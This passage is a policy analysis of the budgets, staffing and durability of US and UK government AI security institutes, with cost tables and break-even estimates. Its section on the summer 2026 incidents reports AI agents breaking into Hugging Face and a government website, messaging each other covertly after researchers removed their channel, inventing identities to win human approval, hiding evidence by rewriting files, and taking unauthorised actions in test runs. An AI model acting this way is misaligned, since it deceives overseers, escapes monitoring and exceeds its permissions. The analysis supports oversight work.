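Two bills would give the centre a legal basis. Senators Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper, both Democrats, and Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn, both Republicans, introduced one of them, the Future of AI Innovation Act, on 26 February 2026. MeriTalk reports that the act would also make it easier for agencies to hire technical experts and would require audits of temporary fellows. A Senate committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but it did not become law.

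Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the text of the bill, defines the centre's purpose as continued American leadership in developing and evaluating AI. The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and require a study of whether it should leave NIST.

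Obernolte does not think $20 million is enough. At the committee's meeting he proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the proposal, saying nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. A month later he told Kratsios that the true figure would be "closer to $100 million". Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the increase. Transformer's sources attribute the lower figure to House rules, which kept the bill under a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

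Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. That limit could matter as much as the budget, because more money is of little use if the centre cannot hire enough testers.

Neither bill had become law by the end of November 2026. Both will expire if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January, and their supporters would then have to reintroduce them in a new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Lofgren's support suggests that the change in control need not hurt the centre, but the House and Senate versions still differ. Neither version would guarantee an appropriation, and Congress has left OTA unfunded since 1995 even though the law that created it is still in force.

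The administration has asked for more money for the centre than Obernolte's bill would authorise. In a June presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) said that the president's fiscal 2027 request would raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million. The stated aims include faster innovation and American dominance over foreign competitors, so some of the increase might not pay for safety tests. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The centre's budget would more than double while NIST was shedding staff and projects, and other NIST managers would have good reason to resent the centre.

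The House Appropriations Committee approved its own version by 32 votes to 28 in May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). According to the committee's Democrats, it would give those NIST programmes $725 million, $119 million less than in 2026. The Senate's draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), is dated 12 November. The accompanying *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields the committee wants NIST to support.

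None of this was law at the start of December. The stopgap held spending at last year's levels until 11 December, a yearly rate of about $10 million for CAISSI. Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026) reports that Patty Murray, the Democrat due to lead Senate appropriations, wanted another stopgap until her party took control. If she gets it, CAISSI will probably wait until 2027 for the increase the president requested in spring 2026.

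### The British record

The British institute started with much more money. In 2023 the government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. Ministers said they would repeat the institute's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided it could show it needed the money. The 2025 spending review, which set departments' budgets for several years, gave the institute £240 million. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, puts the institute's yearly budget at about £66 million.

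A spending review lets a manager offer a three-year contract or reserve computing time with some confidence, although a later government can change the plan. CAISSI's managers knew their funding only up to 11 December.

The institute has used its money to grow, from more than 30 technical staff in May 2024 to more than 100 about a year later. These totals do not show how many experienced evaluators left in the meantime, so turnover could have been heavy.

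Its leadership has changed too. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. A year later the government appointed Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, as vice-chair of the institute (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026) and security adviser to a new AI taskforce. By the end of November two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, were signing the institute's correspondence with the prime minister (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The American centre had no permanent director at the time.

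In February 2025 the British government narrowed the institute's work and replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. It told the institute to concentrate on dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and said that it would not deal with freedom of speech. The institute kept its staff and later got more money. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, founded the institute and it has continued under Labour, whereas the White House pandemic office repeatedly failed to survive a change of leader.

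The AI Security Institute describes itself on its website as a directorate of the science department. It has no powers over companies, but Transformer reports that it contributes to the work of regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. In a recent published study, the institute found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

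The UK institute may find it harder to keep its voluntary access to models. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes its position as delicate while calls for regulation grow. Companies might share less with testers who could later block a product, although a legal right of access would make the institute less dependent on their goodwill.

### Whether Britain spends six or eight times as much

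Transformer says that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press says that CAISI gets about one-eighth as much as UK AISI. Neither explains its calculation, but both figures are easy to reproduce. In October 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound.

| British budget | American budget | Ratio |
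|---|---|---|
| £66m a year, or $89m | $15m, including one year of the loan | 5.9 |
| £60m a year, or $81m, if the £240m covers four years | $10m | About 8 |
| £66m a year, or $89m | $11m, NIST's own starting figure | About 8 |
| £66m a year, or $89m | $10m | 8.9 |

The difference comes mostly from the loan. Six is the better figure for comparing what the two institutes could do in 2026, because CAISI could spend the borrowed money. About nine is better for comparing how firmly each is funded, because the loan will run out. Transformer's figures also imply that Britain spends up to twice as much per member of staff. Some of that money goes to outside researchers through grants, and some presumably goes to computing.

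The gap between the British and American budgets is about to widen, because the British government's October package adds £120 million for UK AISI. If the institute spends it over three years, its budget will rise to about £106 million ($142 million) a year. That is 14 times the American appropriation, and would be five times the American figure even if Congress granted the full $28 million request.

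### Brussels, Ottawa and Tokyo

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, and that year's AI Act gave the office legal powers to demand documents from companies, test their general-purpose models and seek fines. The companies' duties began in August 2025, and the act allowed the Commission to enforce them from August 2026. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on research funding, industrial policy or other parts of the law. A quiet year is less dangerous for this office because it still has legal duties to carry out, but the law does not set how many technical experts it must employ.

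Canada opened an institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That is C$10 million a year, less than the US CAISI's appropriation, but Canada planned the funding for all five years at the start. The institute also relies on an existing network of universities and research institutes, which can keep experts employed even in years when the government doesn't need them.

Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside a public agency for information technology, with much of the staff on loan from other organizations. It had about 30 people in late 2025, when the government announced plans to expand it towards 200, roughly the size of the British institute.

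The international network of government institutes also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and now describes its purpose as measurement and evaluation. A name change is a poor sign of decline, because the American centre kept its funding and its work when it became CAISI in 2025 and lost directors and publications almost a year later.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. An agent is a model that can take a series of actions on its own, such as running programs or visiting websites. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI Systems* reports that OpenAI's agents had left each other messages in an internal database, and that they found another way to communicate after researchers removed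 it. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website during training, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

UK AISI saw similar behaviour in its own laboratory. During a test, Mythos reportedly tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions and rewrote files to hide the evidence, all without specific instructions. Researchers stopped the test after about an hour. The institute said it had not previously seen risks from autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without prompting.

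These incidents are the best test so far of whether governments need such institutes, and they strengthen the case for them. Several serious events happened within a few months, so the institutes looked likely to be needed much more often than pandemic responders. Most of what the public knew about the break-ins came from the companies that had caused them, which gave governments a reason to want their own experts.

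But a larger testing institute would not necessarily have prevented the break-ins. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a company's own tests, and the Australian one during training. An institute that receives a model shortly before release would have started testing too late to prevent either. To catch such break-ins, its staff would need to inspect a company's systems during training and testing, and neither the American nor the British institute has a legal right to do that. More money would help with this only if companies or legislators also granted access.

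The two governments responded differently:

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Work | CAISSI had a part in the administration's framework for testing models before release | UK AISI continued to test new models and share findings with developers |
| New arrangements | A voluntary accord with companies in September and a Super Intelligence Force in October | A vice-chair who also advised the government's AI taskforce |
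| New money by the end of November | None from Congress | £120m announced |

In the United States, Obernolte cited the Hugging Face attack at the July hearing as proof that CAISI's work was urgent, and Kratsios agreed that the centre could use more resources. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. But the administration's request for $28 million was public by June, so it was not a response to the attack.

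The White House gave most of the new work to groups other than CAISSI. Under the September accord, companies promised internal checks, outside audits and board reviews. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Trump then put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, with senior officials from the trade commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel agency. CBS News' account does not list anyone from CAISSI among its leaders. These officials may together have more power than a small centre in NIST has ever had, but they still need someone who can test a model and explain the results.

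Britain announced its extra money about three months after OpenAI's disclosure, just before the budget of 28 October. The Straits Times links the money to the incidents, and the timing fits, though ministers had other reasons to spend, including fears about biological threats. The serious flaws that AI models found in PHP, a widely used programming language, are a less likely cause. They led governments and companies to shut down websites on 22 October, only a day or two before the announcement, when the package must have been nearly complete.

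The £120 million was part of a larger programme. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* lists another £100 million for an AI biosecurity laboratory, £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, and £130 million for cyber-defence. OpenAI and Anthropic are to contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models in the biosecurity work. These credits make the government more dependent on two companies whose products UK AISI examines, although the credits do not go to the institute itself.

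A budget increase during a scare can also cause trouble later. If UK AISI uses the £120 million to hire permanent staff and the government does not renew it, the institute will have to shrink when the money runs out. It would be safer to spend part of the money on computing equipment and fixed-term projects, and to hire permanent evaluators only as fast as the regular budget can support them. CAISI's supporters in both parties, by contrast, agreed in July that it needed more money, but in early December it was still waiting for Congress to finish a budget due to start on 1 October.

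## Setting a minimum budget and staff for an AI safety institute

Obernolte withdrew his $100 million proposal in June 2026, leaving open how much money and how many experts the American centre needs. A rough estimate can start from the jobs an AI institute must be able to do. Only some of those jobs are standby work, so the lessons from stockpiles and factories only partly apply.

### How far the comparison holds

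An AI institute's staff test new models all year, so most of their work is not standby, and demand for their help is growing. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyber-attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He also cited a letter in which UK AISI warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

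Many of those attacks create no work for the institute. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that after one of them hit Britain's work and pensions department in late November, the department turned to the National Cyber Security Centre and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre. The weaknesses attackers were exploiting that autumn were not new, and defending against them does not usually take an expert on frontier models.

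The standby part of an AI institute is the ability, at short notice, to test a model that may be dangerous or to investigate an AI agent that has done something its operators did not intend. Britain is putting some of this work in a separate body. Its October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to such incidents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

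The most useful lesson for this standby work comes from the vaccine plants, where Emergent's staff had practised on small batches and failed when they had to make two vaccines at full scale. Running planned tests every day likewise only partly prepares an evaluator for an investigation, which may mean reconstructing an agent's actions from incomplete logs that a company controls. An AI team also needs veterans to train newcomers, as the submarine yards did. Like the pandemic office, an institute needs someone senior enough to make other officials act on its findings.

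About 95% of the F-22 tools were still available after five years in storage, but a set of AI tests can be out of date within a year. An AI institute therefore can't usefully be shut down and stored until it is needed.

The incidents of 2026 have brought offers of money, so at present a nearer danger than quiet years is that other urgent work will take up the staff's time. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes Burnham offering UK AISI's expertise to other countries and AI companies, and promising that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The same staff would have to investigate an incident.

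### What an institute can lose

Specialists leave for better pay. In 2025 leading AI companies advertised research posts at more than $300,000, plus shares, at least 50% more than the American centre's usual maximum. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre "has experienced departures" but gives no number.

**Relations with developers** depend on trust between particular people, because companies share their models voluntarily. They dealt with three heads of the American centre between April and July 2026. UK AISI has a written research agreement with Google DeepMind, which can outlast the people who negotiated it, though either side could lose interest.

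Security clearances belong to individuals, so the institute loses them when people leave. In early 2025, even the fastest 90% of first-time top-secret clearances in the United States took about eight months on average. A new evaluator may therefore get clearance only after the developer has released a successor to the model she was hired to test.

**Secure computing** can become inadequate even if every machine still works. In July 2026 UK AISI gave advanced AI agents a hacking challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions against real people or online projects. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that investigators found no harm, and that the tests deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards. The results are weak evidence of how often ordinary products misbehave, but they show that a test laboratory now has to contain the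 software it tests.

**Test suites** lose their value when every new model passes them, because they can no longer show which model is more dangerous. When Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, came out in 2024, the best model solved fewer than one in five. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of them when allowed repeated attempts. Tests can also miss new kinds of problems, such as the "control incidents" that three American agencies, including NIST, defined in October 2026. In these incidents, a capable agent breaches the limits on its task without anyone telling it to. A test that measures only what a model can do when asked would not detect them.

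### How many people it needs

An institute with 40 specialists that loses 25% of them each year and hires nobody would have 30 after one year and about 23 after two. The 25% is an assumption. At 15% it would have about 29 left after two years, and at 35% about 17.

To return from 23 staff to 40 within a year, the institute would have to hire about 25 people, because some staff would keep leaving. It would then have more newcomers than veterans. If its staff could grow by only 50% a year, recovery would take about 17 months.

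Even an institute that fills every vacancy has fewer trained people than posts. If hiring takes six months and a recruit needs another six to work unaided, an institute with 40 posts and the same 25% loss has about 36 people on staff on average, 31 of them fully trained. If waiting for a clearance stretches hiring to a year, the number of trained people falls to 28.

The minimum depends on how many separate skills the institute needs. The teams listed in the AI Security Institute's *Current openings* suggest eight: hacking, autonomous behaviour, chemical and biological risks, influence on people, alignment, attacks on safeguards, test software and the forensics of AI agents. If each skill has two trained people, and each person has a 25% chance of leaving within a year, the institute has a 40% chance of losing at least one skill that year unless it finds replacements. With three people per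 skill, the chance is 12%.

A minimum of three specialists per skill is therefore much safer than two. It requires 24 trained specialists, or about 31 posts after allowing for vacancies and training. A government could reduce this total by leaving out a skill that another agency already has, or by training each specialist in a second skill.

### What the minimum costs

The prices below are also assumptions. They include $280,000 a year for each specialist, which is a $200,000 salary plus another 40% of that for benefits and office costs. They cover vacant posts as if they were filled, which leaves some money for recruitment.

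| Item | 31 specialist posts | 40 specialist posts |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | $8.7m | $11.2m |
| Eight managers, lawyers and security staff at $200,000 | $1.6m | $1.6m |
| Computing and secure rooms | $5.0m | $5.0m |
| Outside experts and laboratory work | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| **Total** | **$17.3m** | **$19.8m** |

The $10 million a year that Congress now provides is well below this minimum. On that budget, if the institute halved its spending on computing and outside experts, it could afford 17 specialist posts and would have about 13 trained people, fewer than two for each skill. The cost of computing is the least certain, and free access to another agency's machines would lower the minimum to about $12 million.

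The $20 million in Obernolte's bill would pay for the team of 40. But the bill authorises the same sum every year until fiscal 2032. At 3% inflation, $20 million in that year would buy only about as much as $17 million does today, which is the minimum budget.

The centre would struggle to spend $100 million a year well at first. A team of 30 that grows by half each year takes four years to reach 150, so the centre would have to spend much of its early budget on computing, grants and contracts. A budget of $100 million makes more sense if Congress also wants the centre to do more. In June the House science committee added standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers and the tracking of automated AI research to the centre's work, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*. The committee left the centre's funding at $20 million.

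### The break-even probability for an incident team

A team of six whose only job is to investigate incidents would cost about $2.5 million a year to hold, at $280,000 each plus $0.8 million for computing and exercises. If rebuilding the team would cost $2 million, the delay would do $10 million of harm, and the team has a 50% chance of being able to help, the break-even rule gives 2.5 / (0.5 × 12), or 42% a year.

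| Change from these assumptions | Break-even per year |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Rebuilding costs $4m | 36% |
| The team can help 80% of the time | 26% |
| Daily testing pays for 60% of the team | 17% |
| Delay does $100m of harm | 5% |
| Delay does $1bn of harm | 0.5% |
| Delay does no harm | Over 100%, so holding never pays |
| The team can help 10% of the time | Over 100%, so holding never pays |

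The break-even depends mostly on the harm from delay and hardly at all on the restart cost. Miller's *Cyber security* reports that a cyber-attack cost the retailer Marks & Spencer around £300 million (about $400 million) in profit. If a quicker investigation could prevent a quarter of such a loss, the break-even would be 5%. But that attack did not involve a runaway AI agent, and the incidents UK AISI recorded in July did no known harm.

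After the summer of 2026, the yearly chance of an incident looks well above 42%. It is harder to say whether the team could help, because companies decide whether to let it in. If they admit it in one incident out of five and it then succeeds half the time, it can help in 10% of incidents. Even with an incident every year, keeping the team would then be worthwhile only if delay did at least $23 million of harm.

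Britain's new unit has a higher break-even point. If its £40 million covers three years, it costs about $18 million a year. With one incident a year and a 50% chance of helping, it would have to prevent about $36 million of harm and rebuilding costs each time it helped. Several incidents a year would lower that threshold, but the unit would then be in regular use rather than on standby.

### Proposals for keeping the money and the staff

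Obernolte's main argument for a statute is continuity. In January he called it "unhealthy" for each administration to start a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. His bill, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would give the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and require a yearly report on staffing gaps. These provisions would protect the centre's rank better than the pandemic office's law protected that office's staff. But the bill sets a deadline only for appointing the first director, and the centre's legal basis would expire five years after enactment. Another House bill would set up the centre only "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text from the U.S. Congress.

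Obernolte has also worked with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $300 million for the centre over fiscal 2027 to 2029, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Most Democrats oppose the draft because it would override many state AI laws. Britain's multi-year spending review protects funding more firmly.

Both of Obernolte's proposals would allow special pay. H.R. 9363 would let the centre pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice-president's salary. That is about half of the 31 posts in the staffing example. Raising 15 salaries by $80,000 would cost $1.2 million a year. If the raises halved departures among these experts, from about four a year to two, they would save only about $280,000 in training time. Special pay is therefore hard to justify by lower turnover alone. It makes more sense for the few people whose skills the centre can't otherwise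 get.

Kratsios prefers tours of duty, but these would reduce the number of trained staff. If hiring takes six months and training takes another six, a team of 40 posts filled entirely by two-year terms would have only 24 trained people at a time, compared with 31 in the example above. Borrowed staff may also favour the companies they came from, though the audits in Cantwell's Senate bill might reduce that risk.

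Fees from developers could pay for testing without a yearly vote. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version in which companies buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. The objection is that companies would look for a lenient regulator, as American savings banks could. H.R. 9363 includes no fee. Britain's closest equivalent is the £200 million in credits that AI companies have promised for biosecurity work, but these are voluntary and the companies can stop them at any time.

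Burnham's offer to open UK AISI to other countries would let smaller governments share the cost of tests. H.R. 9363 would allow the American centre to exchange staff with foreign institutes, except those in adversary countries. Sharing would keep countries from repeating the same tests, but it would be risky for most of them to give up their own experts. A cut at UK AISI would then hurt all of them at once, and Britain might not be able to share classified findings or a company's secrets.

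### Where the sceptics have a point

Private and university evaluators may do much of the testing better than a government institute, since they can pay more and hire faster. Non-profit groups such as METR already examine models for leading companies. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have the American centre license private auditors. Transformer reports that frontier companies would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The government would still need its own experts to judge the auditors and to work with classified information. BARDA's shortage of contracting staff shows how easily a government can neglect this in-house expertise. The strength of outside evaluators is therefore a better argument for keeping the institute small and skilled than for having none.

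A protected institute could also become too close to the companies or drift from its purpose. Under H.R. 9363, the centre could not publish a company's information without its consent, and no American government body could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. This might make companies more willing to share, but it would give them a say in what the public learns. Drift could be just as damaging, because if the centre moved its testers to the standards work that Kratsios favours, a secure budget would keep funding an institute that could no longer test a dangerous model.

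The strongest objection is that money without authority changes little. The American centre's tests had little influence on the export controls on Anthropic's models. H.R. 9363 would give the centre no power to regulate, and the centre's agreements with companies would remain voluntary. In the incident-team example, a right of access that raised the team's chance of being able to help from 10% to 50% would cut the break-even probability by four-fifths. But doubling the team's budget would double the break-even probability unless the extra staff made the team more effective.

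Britain may gain some of that authority. Miller, whose company monitors its own AI agents, writes that a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the government gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. But when an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her with one. Companies would not be required to report near misses.

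### Signs that an institute is hollowing out

An outsider can check most of these signs without seeing anything secret. The thresholds are rules of thumb.

| What to check | Where to look | When to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | The institute's website and official announcements | An acting head has served for more than six months |
| Trained staff | Questions from legislators, asked separately for each skill | Any skill has fewer than two trained people |
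| Departures | Names on published work, and former staff's public profiles | Lead authors leave and nobody continues their work |
| Recruitment | The careers page, saved every few months | Staff leave but no posts appear, or the same post keeps reappearing |
| Publications | The institute's website | No test results for six months, or results only for foreign models |
| Access to models | Companies' safety documents | New documents no longer credit the institute with any findings |
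| Test suites | Published scores | Most new models score close to the maximum |
| Readiness | Questions about drills | No short-notice test or mock investigation in the past year |
| Money | Budget documents | More than a quarter comes from funds that expire within two years |

A single indicator, such as the number of job openings, can mislead. UK AISI's careers page listed eight openings in October 2026, and at least four of them only invited people to express an interest. That could mean the institute was almost fully staffed, was waiting for its new funding or had slowed its hiring.

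In late 2026 CAISSI had no permanent head and no recent published assessments, and a third of its money came from a temporary loan. It may still have had excellent evaluators. The most useful question Congress could ask is how many trained people CAISSI has left for each skill.
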